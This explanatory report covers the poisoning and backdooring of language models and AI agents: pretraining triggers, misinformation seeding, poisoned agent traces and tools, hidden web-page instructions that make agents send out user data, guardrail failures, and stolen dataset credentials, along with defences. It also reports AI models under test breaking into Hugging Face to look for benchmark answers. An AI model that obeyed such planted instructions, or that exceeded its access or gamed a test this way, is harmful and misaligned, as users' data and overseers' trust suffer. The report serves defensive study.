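| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 | 155,000 |

The largest model needed no more than 250 poisoned documents. If their share of the training data mattered, it would have needed about 5,400, almost 22 times as many as the smallest model. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the larger amount of clean text. But the number of poisoned documents needed stayed similar even when the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models were trained on half or twice as much clean text, so model size cannot be the whole explanation.

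The number 250 is specific to this backdoor. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. When the poison was packed into consecutive batches of 1,024 examples, the model needed about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples, to learn the switch. The researchers think this is because a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and packing the examples together produces fewer updates.

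The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, an 80% success rate required 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. An attacker normally knows neither the learning rate nor the batch size.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a study of fine-tuning in small open models, reports that diluting poisoned data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect. The traits it tested included a preference for owls and a 19th-century persona. This supports the argument against judging safety by the percentage of poisoned data, but it also means that the number of poisoned examples is not a complete guide.

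### Harmful behaviour and later training

Gibberish output is convenient to study because researchers can measure it during pretraining. Testing whether a trigger makes a model obey dangerous requests is harder, because a newly pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse them. Souly and colleagues taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, but they did this during fine-tuning. Their attacker could write both the questions and the answers, which is much more control than someone who plants a web page has.

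*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the experiment makes poisoning a large model more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex policy for stealing data. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in models above 13 billion parameters or holds for more complex behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code.

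Developers also train a model further before release, partly to make it refuse harmful requests, and this may remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not do this with the gibberish models, but they simulated it for the German backdoor, using German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5-turbo, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero for Pythia. However, these examples trained directly against the behaviour that the backdoor produced, and a developer who does not know what a backdoor does may have no examples that oppose it.

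*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed a more dangerous backdoor through all the usual stages of training. The trigger was meant to make a model insert an attacker's payload when it wrote computer commands. Agent traces, the recorded steps of AI agents doing tasks, may offer a more direct way to teach such behaviour. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, of the study's declaration-based poison.

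| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| 4 billion | 1.1 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 12.5 |

In the two larger models, the backdoor became stronger after fine-tuning, possibly because the models had become better at following instructions. A developer who tested the 4-billion-parameter model only after pretraining would have seen the backdoor work about once in 90 attempts, but by the end of training it worked once in eight. The final figure is uncertain, with a range of 1.9% to 22.4%. A second design, which used demonstrations, had no effect in the smallest model after fine-tuning. The same training without poison gave a success rate of zero at every stage.

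Later training therefore weakens some backdoors and leaves others usable. An attack that succeeds 12.5% of the time is much less reliable than the gibberish attack, but an attacker who can trigger the model many times may need only one success.

### Medical misinformation

A trigger such as "SUDO" hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so little else in the training data contradicts the poisoned examples. False claims about vaccines are different because the data also contains a large amount of accurate writing on the subject. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested such claims in a 2025 study for *Nature Medicine*. According to AHRQ's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), they planted false medical information in a training dataset and obtained models that could endanger patients. The dataset was The Pile, an open collection that many developers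 have used.

Researchers used a language model to write 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 articles increased harmful content by 4.8%.

Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, which reposts a news report on the study, gives the results as shares of all answers. More than 10% of answers contained wrong information when 0.01% of the training data was false, and more than 7% were harmful when 0.001% was. A model trained on clean data also gives some bad answers, so these shares don't show how much the poisoning increased them. Cutting the poison tenfold lowered the share by only about three percentage points, so some of the remaining 7% may not have been caused by the attack.

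NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the senior researcher works, reports that the most popular open benchmarks for medical language models could not detect the poisoned models. A benchmark can miss false claims about vaccines because it contains few questions about them, just as a detector can be accurate overall but fail for one user.

As a defence, the researchers developed a filter that checks a model's medical claims against a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links, such as "this drug treats that disease". If an answer links two things that the graph does not, the filter flags it. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* reports that the filter could catch about nine-tenths of the harmful content. The filter does not repair the model, and it could flag correct advice about a new treatment if the graph is out of date. Such a filter would also be hard to build for subjects where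 people disagree about the facts.

Alber and colleagues estimated that poisoning Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is 20 times the 2,000 articles for 20 times the data, so the estimate assumes the poisoned share of the training data has to stay constant. If Souly and colleagues' finding also applied to misinformation, 2,000 articles might be enough.

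The Pile contains an average of more than 200,000 mentions of each medical topic that the researchers examined, and a larger dataset would probably contain more. An attacker trying to change what a model says about vaccines may have to plant more text as the amount of accurate text about vaccines grows, even if the total size of the dataset does not matter. None of these studies varied the amount of accurate text on a topic separately from the total size of the dataset.

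### Getting comments into a training set

The researchers in the misinformation and gibberish experiments put the poison directly into the training data. A real web page must first be collected by a crawler and pass the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely comments that an attacker posts on other people's websites are to get through both steps. To avoid polluting real sites, they inserted the comments into saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that most language-model datasets draw from.

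They scanned 181,857 pages and found comment sections on 3.4%. When they replaced real comments with their own, 71.9% survived the conversion from a web page to plain text. Filters for basic quality, English and writing style then left 5.5% of the remaining pages. The chance that a comment on a random page reaches the training set is the product of the three:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

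To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 random pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible with automated posting. But an attacker can see which pages have comment sections and skip the rest. This removes the first factor and raises the chance per page to about 4%, so around 6,300 such pages would be enough. However, the calculation assumes that the attacker can post in every comment section and that no moderator deletes the comment before the crawler arrives.

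The comparison with 250 documents is also loose, because Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Gibberish is poorly suited to this route because some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

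Frontrunning a Wikipedia snapshot would take fewer attempts. If 6.5% of malicious edits reach the snapshot, poisoning 250 articles would require about 3,800 edits in one day, though Wikipedia's editors would probably notice. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.004% of the dataset. Souly and colleagues quote a much higher 0.27% for an earlier version of Dolma, which implies that Wikipedia supplied about 4% of that version. Even 0.004% of Dolma 3 would be far more than 250 articles.

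Online advertisements also place an outsider's words on other people's pages, but they did not work as a poisoning route because the plain text that the crawler's tools extracted did not include them.

Graf and colleagues then tested whether comments could change a model. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. These passages made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens. The models became more likely to complete new sentences in favour of the attacker's chosen company, and among the base models the effect stayed roughly the same as model size increased.

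Fine-tuning on clean conversations weakened the preference more in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports the opposite trend, with the largest model keeping the strongest backdoor. The difference may arise because ordinary fine-tuning affects a general preference whenever the model discusses related subjects, but does not affect the response to a trigger string that is absent from the data.

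### Campaigns that seed the web

Some groups already publish large amounts of text that seems intended for AI models. The best-known case is Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), which reports findings by the monitoring company NewsGuard. Few people read them. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

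The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, concluded that the network's main aim was probably to influence chatbots (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). The group calls this "LLM grooming". NewsGuard then asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated its narratives in 33% of their answers.

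This evidence doesn't fully support Meduza's headline. The 3.6 million articles show that somebody planted the pages, and the 33% shows that chatbots repeated the claims, but neither shows that the claims came from training data. A chatbot with web search can repeat a page that its model never trained on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found chatbots citing the network's sites as sources, which suggests that at least some of the material came from searches. It also found links to the network in Wikipedia articles, which could be another way for the network's claims to enter training data.

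Alyukov and Makhortykh (2025) dispute the grooming explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, having found little evidence for it in a small test. Chatbots mentioned Kremlin-linked sites only occasionally, and may have done so because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If nobody else has written about an invented event, a search for it will return the site that invented it. Deliberate seeding and data voids can work together, however, since many false articles on an obscure subject would have the least competition.

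Opponents of AI have also built tools that feed bad data to crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of three of these tools. Poison Fountain serves text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. The other two are tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time. The best known, Nepenthes, appeared in January 2025.

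Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from these tools in Common Crawl, and one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a filtered dataset that developers use for pretraining. They also ran samples through the filters that developers apply to such data. About two-thirds of Poison Fountain's code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, but 93.6% passed a public code filter, compared with 95.0% of real code. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text passed, which may help explain why so little of it appeared in FineWeb.

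The 564 pages are not comparable to the 250 documents, because the documents all paired the same trigger with the same response, while the pages contain many unrelated errors. Most dataset builders also filter Common Crawl heavily before anyone trains on it. Zhang and colleagues traced the pages into the archive and the dataset, which is strong evidence that planted text can get that far but does not show that any model learned from it.

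The evidence that poisoning has an effect is stronger for images, though it comes from laboratory tests. Nightshade is a tool that alters artwork so that image generators learn the wrong meaning for a word. Zhang and colleagues note that its developers could corrupt one prompt in the generator Stable Diffusion XL with fewer than 100 altered images, and that people downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days. The download figure does not show how many altered images ended up in a training set, and later work found that trainers can weaken such protections with simple steps such as enlarging the images.

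To prove that a campaign had changed a language model, researchers would first have to switch off its web search. They could then compare its answers with those of an otherwise identical model trained without the planted pages. Graf and colleagues could make that comparison because they trained both versions themselves. Only the developer of a commercial chatbot has its training data, and retraining a large model just to remove a few thousand pages would be very expensive. Comparing versions trained before and after the pages appeared would be cheaper, but those versions would also differ in many other ways.

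## Recorded agent runs and downloaded fine-tuning datasets

A planted web page can also poison a model through an AI agent that visits the page. An agent is a language model that carries out a task step by step, for example by clicking through a website or running computer commands. At each step it reads an observation, such as a web page or a program's output, and chooses an action. The agent's trace records these observations and actions in order.

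Operators keep traces, which are logs of what an agent did, and developers also use them to train new agents. A developer may have a large "teacher" model attempt thousands of tasks and fine-tune a smaller "student" model on the successful traces, or may download traces that someone else recorded. The student learns to take the action the teacher took after a similar observation, so each action is in effect the label for what came before it.

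The table shows an invented trace from a shop's customer service agent, next to a poisoned copy.

| What the agent reads | Action in the clean trace | Action in the poisoned trace |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks to change a delivery address | Look up the account | Look up the account |
| The account record (the poisoned copy has an extra line that resembles legal small print) | Look up the order | Send the record to an outside server, then look up the order |
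| The order, which has not shipped | Change the address | Change the address |

The customer gets the new address in both traces, so a developer who keeps every successful run would keep both. After training on enough poisoned copies, the student model sends the record whenever it sees the trigger, which is the extra line.

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways to plant such a backdoor. The attacker can supply poisoned traces, tamper with the websites or tools that the teacher uses during recording, or publish a base model that already contains the backdoor. A revised version of the paper, presented at a conference in May 2026, has four screening models instead of two.

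### Supplying poisoned traces

The first benchmark, tau-bench, simulates customer service. The researchers had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model attempt 500 retail tasks ten times each, with GPT-4o playing the customer, and kept about 4,000 successful traces. They added poisoned traces, fine-tuned smaller Qwen2.5 models on the mixture and tested those models on 115 other tasks. An attack counted as successful if the agent sent out the customer's details when the trigger was present.

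| Poisoned traces | 40 | 80 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to clean traces | 1% | 2% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Attack success rate | 0% | 1% | 97% | 99.7% |

The second benchmark, WebArena, tests agents on imitation websites. The training data was an existing set of 45,000 single steps, each with one observation and one action. The researchers copied some steps, added an invisible element to the page and replaced the action with one that sent the user's goal to an outside server. With 454 poisoned steps, or 1%, the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time. The attack needed at least 225 poisoned steps to have any effect.

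According to the 2025 abstract, poisoning 2% of traces is enough for an attack to succeed over 80% of the time. The revised results support this for the web agent, but poisoning 2% of traces had almost no effect on tau-bench. The numbers of poisoned traces are close to the 250 documents that can plant a backdoor in pretraining. However, Boisvert and colleagues kept the amount of clean data fixed, so their results cannot show whether the number of poisoned traces matters more than their share of the dataset.

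Larger models were easier to poison. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The backdoor also carried over from poisoned retail traces to airline tasks, where the 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 82% of tasks with the trigger and the 3-billion-parameter model in 1%.

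The trigger's wording also affected how often it worked. On WebArena, at a 5% poisoning rate, a passage of ordinary prose about website accessibility worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length worked only 8.4% of the time. This suggests that a model learns a trigger more easily when it reads like ordinary text, which also makes it harder to notice.

Poisoning had little effect on ordinary performance. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of retail tasks before fine-tuning, 41.7% after training on clean traces, and 35.4% when the data included 200 poisoned traces. The six-point loss may be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of about 2.6 points and the loss was smaller with ten times as many poisoned traces. A developer who had no model trained on clean data for comparison would see only a large improvement over the original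 model.

### One web page, from teacher to student

An attacker may not need to supply any traces. In the WebArena version of the second attack, the poison starts as text on a page that is hidden from human visitors but included in the text description the agent reads. The hidden text tells AI agents to report their goal to an outside server before continuing.

The developer's collection program runs hundreds of copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each with a different personality, to explore websites. One of them opens the page, follows the instructions hidden in it and reports its goal. Every four steps, a second copy of the model summarises the run and writes a goal that would explain it. A third copy scores how well the steps fit that goal, and the program stores only runs with high scores.

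Some poisoned runs passed both checks. The final dataset contained 1,242 poisoned steps (2.3%), each of which contained the hidden text and showed the agent obeying it. The developer then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the dataset. When the new agent encountered the same hidden text during a user's task, it sent out the user's goal 91.65% of the time. It completed about 16% of ordinary tasks, up from 0.6% before fine-tuning.

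On tau-bench, the attacker controlled a tool instead of a page. The tool's output included instructions to send the customer's details to a fake compliance log. With 200 poisoned traces in its training data, the student model followed these instructions every time.

In both tests the trigger was the planted instruction itself, so the attack might just be indirect prompt injection. To test this, Boisvert and colleagues showed the same instructions to the students before fine-tuning. The students followed them 17% of the time on tau-bench and 41% on WebArena, so training made them much more vulnerable. But a comparison with students trained on clean traces would be fairer, because the untrained web agent could hardly complete any task, and clean training might also have made it better at following the attacker's instructions.

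The attack fails if the teacher ignores the planted instructions. The stored trace would then pair the attack with a correct action, which might teach the student to resist it. A developer can reduce the risk by choosing a teacher that rarely follows planted instructions.

Practice tasks can also mislead an agent. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested coding agents that rewrite their own tools after attempting a benchmark. One poisoned benchmark led them to load configuration files permissively on later tasks, where a safe method would have been enough. A second benchmark was meant to make agents write backdoored code, but one version of it failed completely on one of the three platforms.

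### Base models that are already poisoned

For the third attack, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. On tau-bench, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena, it worked every time, even though the clean data was the original dataset with all the poison removed.

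Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that malware scanners look for harmful code in a model file, but a backdoor is in the weights. It also cites Anthropic's finding that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

A method called Watch the Weights looks for backdoors by comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. It finds the main directions in which the weights changed, then flags any task that activates those directions unusually strongly. It detected every attack in Boisvert and colleagues' tests, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on tau-bench and all of them on WebArena. The researchers attribute these false alarms to the data used to define "normal", which did not match the agent's real work closely enough.

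### Filters that read one step at a time

Boisvert and colleagues screened the training data with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to recognise harmful text. Each cell shows the percentage of poisoned examples caught, then the percentage of clean examples wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail | WebArena, supplied traces | tau-bench, supplied traces | WebArena, poisoned pages | tau-bench, poisoned tool |
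|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard mostly flagged addresses and card numbers, which customer service conversations normally contain. The only useful result was AprielGuard's on poisoned pages, where the stored text includes an explicit command to the agent. Boisvert and colleagues object that hundreds of poisoned steps would remain, more than the 225 that had some effect in the earlier test. That is true if the developer only deletes what the filter flags, but about 860 correct detections with no false alarms would also be a clear warning that something was wrong with the collection process.

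Guardrails that monitored the finished agent did little better. Llama Firewall and Granite Guardian stopped none of the attacks on tau-bench and about 5% of those on WebArena.

General-purpose models gave inconsistent results as judges of the agent's behaviour. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini caught every attack without a false alarm, while the larger GPT-5 caught 29%. On tau-bench, GPT-5 mini caught no attacks and flagged 89% of harmless cases. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmarks to context, since sending data to a server is harmless in some tasks. Their instructions to the judges may also have contributed, because the WebArena version asked the judge to look for attempts to smuggle data out and the tau-bench version did not mention them.

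### Coding agents that run an attacker's code

A backdoored coding agent can do more damage, because it usually runs commands with its user's permissions. *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 Microsoft security post by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, which is called remote code execution.

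The post is probably based on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study with Northeastern University that three of the post's contributors also worked on. *Kerkoporta* examines an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process and publishes the finished model. Its experiments therefore show what a poisoned checkpoint can do, but not what would happen if an honest developer downloaded the traces and trained on them.

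The clean data consisted of traces, or recorded runs, of a large Qwen3.5 model solving about 2,400 coding tasks in Claude Code, a harness that gives a model its tools and runs the commands it requests. The researchers copied some traces, put a trigger word into a tool's output, and had the model respond with one of three malicious commands. The first deleted the user's working files, the second sent every later command to the attacker, and the third gave the attacker remote control. Each poisoned trace had a clean copy without the trigger, so that a model trained on the data would learn to react only to the trigger.

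They tested models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on five software projects that were not in the training data. With up to 240 poisoned traces (10% of the number of clean traces), the attack never worked on these projects, although it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training. With 600 poisoned traces it succeeded 33% to 63% of the time, and with 1,200 it succeeded 84% to 95% of the time.

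Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 traces on tau-bench, but their test tasks came from the same simulated shop as the training data. The two studies also used different models and training methods, so the gap between their results has no single clear cause. Whatever the cause, a few hundred poisoned traces do not guarantee a backdoor that works in every setting.

Syros and colleagues warn against comparing the 1,200 traces with the 500,000 synthetic documents used for the main attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Pretraining documents and agent traces are different units, and the earlier attack involved only single commands.

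Modern models write out their reasoning before acting, and in the poisoned traces this reasoning included sentences about noticing the trigger and deciding to run the command. When the researchers removed those sentences, the attack's success rate on new projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. Anyone who read the reasoning in such a dataset would probably find the attack. However, Syros and colleagues cite work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless, and they suggest that similar training could hide this backdoor too.

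Poisoning made the models worse at ordinary coding, so the attacker then briefly trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks. The table shows average benchmark scores and the success rate of the command that leaks the user's activity, all in percent.

| Model and measure | Original | After poisoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion: TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
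| 4 billion: SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 4 billion: attack success | – | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| 9 billion: TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9 billion: SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |
| 9 billion: attack success | – | 84.1 | 83.8 |

Syros and colleagues conclude that this step recovers most or all of the lost performance. For the larger model, that holds only if we exclude runs that exceeded the time limit. The smaller model beat the original on one benchmark, but the original had not received the extra training.

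More importantly, reinforcement learning left the backdoor intact. Boisvert and colleagues had not tested this but had predicted it, because a reward for finishing the task does not penalise a harmful extra step.

### Isolated collection environments

A developer can record agent runs on private copies of websites, using tools they control and no connection to the outside internet, so that outsiders cannot alter a page between visits. But the copies may include reviews and forum posts from the original site, and any of these could contain planted instructions. A closed set of websites also gives a model trained on these runs less variety to learn from.

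Blocking outside connections does not fully protect the training data. If the teacher tries to send out a customer's record and the network blocks it, no data leaks, but the attempt remains in the trace as an example for the student model to imitate. The developer has to discard that trace. Blocked connections help the developer find such traces, because a teacher working in a simulated shop has no reason to contact an unknown server.

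### Reviewing actions as well as text

The guardrails missed most of the poison because the trigger looked like ordinary text and the action was not obviously harmful. A simpler check would list every type of action in the dataset and every address that received data.

This check might have exposed all the poison on WebArena. Boisvert and colleagues added the agent's ability to send data to a server, so the original traces presumably never used it, and every step that did would have been poisoned. The reviewer could also compare each action with the task, since changing a delivery address does not require sending the customer's record to another company.

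Checking whether the observations are consistent with each other may also help. In an abridged example that Boisvert and colleagues published, the record containing the trigger belongs to a different customer from the one asking for help, though a careful attacker would avoid that mistake.

Coding traces are harder to review. Agents routinely download packages and run scripts from the internet, so one more download would not stand out. A developer could limit manual review to commands that contact a new address, delete many files or change settings that persist after the task ends. Boisvert and colleagues suggest using a model that scores each step instead of only the final result, but they have not tested this.

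### A record for each trace

Provenance for a trace should include the teacher's version, the pages it visited, the tools it used and the program that decided to keep the run. With this information, a developer who finds one poisoned trace can find others from the same source. In the WebArena experiment, AprielGuard missed about 380 poisoned steps. If the records had listed the page each step came from, the developer could have removed every step from the pages where the filter detected poisoning, including those it missed.

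A dishonest supplier can invent these details, and an attacker who steals a trusted publisher's account may poison its dataset. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) makes the broader point that hashes, signatures and lineage records improve transparency but do not show that a model behaves safely.

For coding traces, the developer can also repeat the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the project. If the recorded output contains a line that is missing from the new output, somebody may have added it. This resembles rebuilding an intrusion dataset from its captured packets. Repeating the commands is less practical for live websites, whose content changes, and it won't help if the supplied project already contains the trigger.

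### Testing the finished agent

Ordinary benchmarks measure whether the agent completes its tasks, and a backdoored agent usually does. A better test would give the agent fake customer records and passwords in an isolated system and log every attempt to send them out. The test also has to include the trigger. A developer who trained the agent can test it on observations from the training data, which will include any trigger planted there. Those observations may not include a trigger that came with a poisoned base model, and someone who downloaded a finished model usually does not have its training data.

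The test also needs to use the harness the agent will work in. Syros and colleagues trained one backdoor to run only if Claude Code offered a particular scheduling tool. With the tool available, the attack succeeded 63% of the time on the smaller model and 95% on the larger one. It never succeeded when they removed the tool or switched to another harness, Pi. Their benchmark setup gave agents only a few of Claude Code's roughly 40 tools, and a safety test with a similarly short list could easily leave out the tool that triggers the backdoor.

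Tests can miss the trigger, so Syros and colleagues also recommend sandboxing agents and minimizing their permissions. A customer service agent that can contact only the shop's own systems cannot send a record to an attacker's server, even if it has learned to do so. Coding agents need broader access, but a developer can run them in a disposable copy of the project, without passwords or an open internet connection, and inspect the changes before accepting them.

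## Stolen publishing credentials and the signing of datasets

A developer who downloads agent traces or a table of intrusion data trusts the account that published them, but someone other than the owner may control that account. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models and datasets, programs upload and edit files with an access token, which works like a password. Anyone with a token that has write permission can replace a dataset that thousands of people use, and the new files will appear under the owner's name.

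### Tokens in public code

Programmers sometimes publish scripts that contain a token. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, describes how the company Lasso Security searched for such tokens on Hugging Face and on the code-sharing site GitHub. The tokens are easy to search for because they start with the same few characters. GitHub displayed only 100 of about 2,400 matches, so the researchers repeated the search with different pairs of letters after those characters. They then sent each token to a Hugging Face service that reports whether it is valid, who owns it and what it permits.

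They found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Tokens from 655 users had write permission, and 77 of these could write to an organisation's repositories, the folders that hold its models and datasets. (TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* gives the 655 as organisations, but Lanyado's post counts users.)

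The researchers could write to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. Lanyado does not name the datasets, so their users cannot tell whether they were at risk. To demonstrate their access, the researchers created an empty model repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account, but they do not report changing any dataset. Many of the organisations revoked their tokens the same day. Anyone could have run the same searches earlier, but Lasso's work does not show whether anyone did.

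### Incidents in 2026

Some public training datasets contain working credentials. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the company Truffle Security scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of them. These included 237 Hugging Face tokens with write permission and 70 with administrator rights over an organisation. Someone who downloads one dataset may therefore find a token that lets them alter another. The researchers checked that the credentials worked but did not use them to change anything.

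In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in its data-processing software and run code on one of its machines. They then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

Forlini (2026) explains in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the intruders were AI models that OpenAI was testing. Between 9 and 13 July, they searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to a security benchmark called ExploitGym.

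Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public datasets. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this does not show that the intruders had no write access. The intruders wanted to read answers, which makes tampering less likely. A Hugging Face employee also told Forlini that the intruders ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

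None of these three cases includes a proven change to a dataset:

| Case | Data taken or accessed | Possible alteration | Proven alteration of a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, 2023 | A private Microsoft model, downloaded as a test; over 10,000 private models within reach | 14 widely used datasets | None |
| Truffle, 2026 | Size and account information only | Datasets that the 237 write tokens could reach | None |
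| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Some internal datasets and service credentials | Extent of write access unclear | None found |

The same distinction applies to labelling firms and data vendors. A thief who copies a firm's finished labels learns what its customers will train on, which could help the thief plan an attack, but the labels stay correct. To poison them, the thief needs write access before delivery. Customers who receive only the finished file have no earlier version to compare it with.

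### When a dataset changes under the same name

Training scripts often refer to a dataset only by its name, and Hugging Face's download library fetches the latest version by default. Suppose an attacker with a stolen token changes 100 labels in a popular table on Tuesday, and the owner restores it on Thursday. On Wednesday, dozens of companies run scheduled retraining jobs on fresh machines, and each job downloads the poisoned table without anyone deciding to switch versions.

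Restoring the table does not repair the models already trained on it. A company that recorded only the dataset's name will not know whether it trained its model on the Tuesday version.

Ayrey found a working Amazon cloud key that somebody had pasted into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and other people's copies of it reproduced the conversation about 18 times. Poisoned rows could spread in the same way. Each copy has its own name and owner, so the rows would remain in the copies after the original was corrected.

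Automatic downloads are also risky because some datasets come with their own loading program, which can run an attacker's code before anyone checks the rows for poison. One of the two flaws in the July breach involved such a program.

### Fixing the version and comparing the hash

Hugging Face stores a history of each dataset and gives every saved version an identifier calculated from its contents. A developer can pin a version by putting its identifier in the training script. In the example above, a job pinned to Monday's version would still have downloaded Monday's labels on Wednesday. The script needs the full identifier because the account owner, or someone with stolen credentials, can make a name such as "main" or "v2" point to different files.

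A pinned job also misses legitimate corrections, such as the repaired labels for the 2017 intrusion dataset, so someone has to compare new versions with the pinned one from time to time and decide whether to switch. And if the developer first pins the dataset on Wednesday, the job will keep using the poisoned version.

The developer can next compare the downloaded file's hash with a trusted value, ideally one they recorded after reviewing that version. A hash on the dataset's own page offers little protection, since the thief can replace that too. It is also sensible to keep a local copy of the reviewed file in case the publisher deletes the original.

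### Verifying the publisher's signature

A developer downloading a file for the first time has no earlier hash to compare against. A digital signature can help because creating one requires a private key, which the access token does not contain. The publisher keeps this key secret and uses it to sign the file's hash. Anyone can then check the signature with the publisher's public key.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how this works. Take the file with the numbers 3, 8 and 5 from the start of this report, whose crude hash h is their sum, 16. The private key is 7 and the public key is 3, and both calculations keep only the remainder after division by 33 (written "mod 33"). The publisher calculates the signature s:

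s = h⁷ mod 33 = 16⁷ mod 33 = 25

The developer reverses the calculation with the public key:

s³ mod 33 = 25³ mod 33 = 16

This matches the file's hash, so the signature is valid. If a thief changes the 8 to a 9, the hash becomes 17, but the signature still gives 16. The thief would need the private key to sign the new hash. In this example anyone could work out the private 7 from the public 3 and 33, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes this impractical on today's computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could break RSA. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from six government agencies, recommends newer methods designed to resist such attacks.

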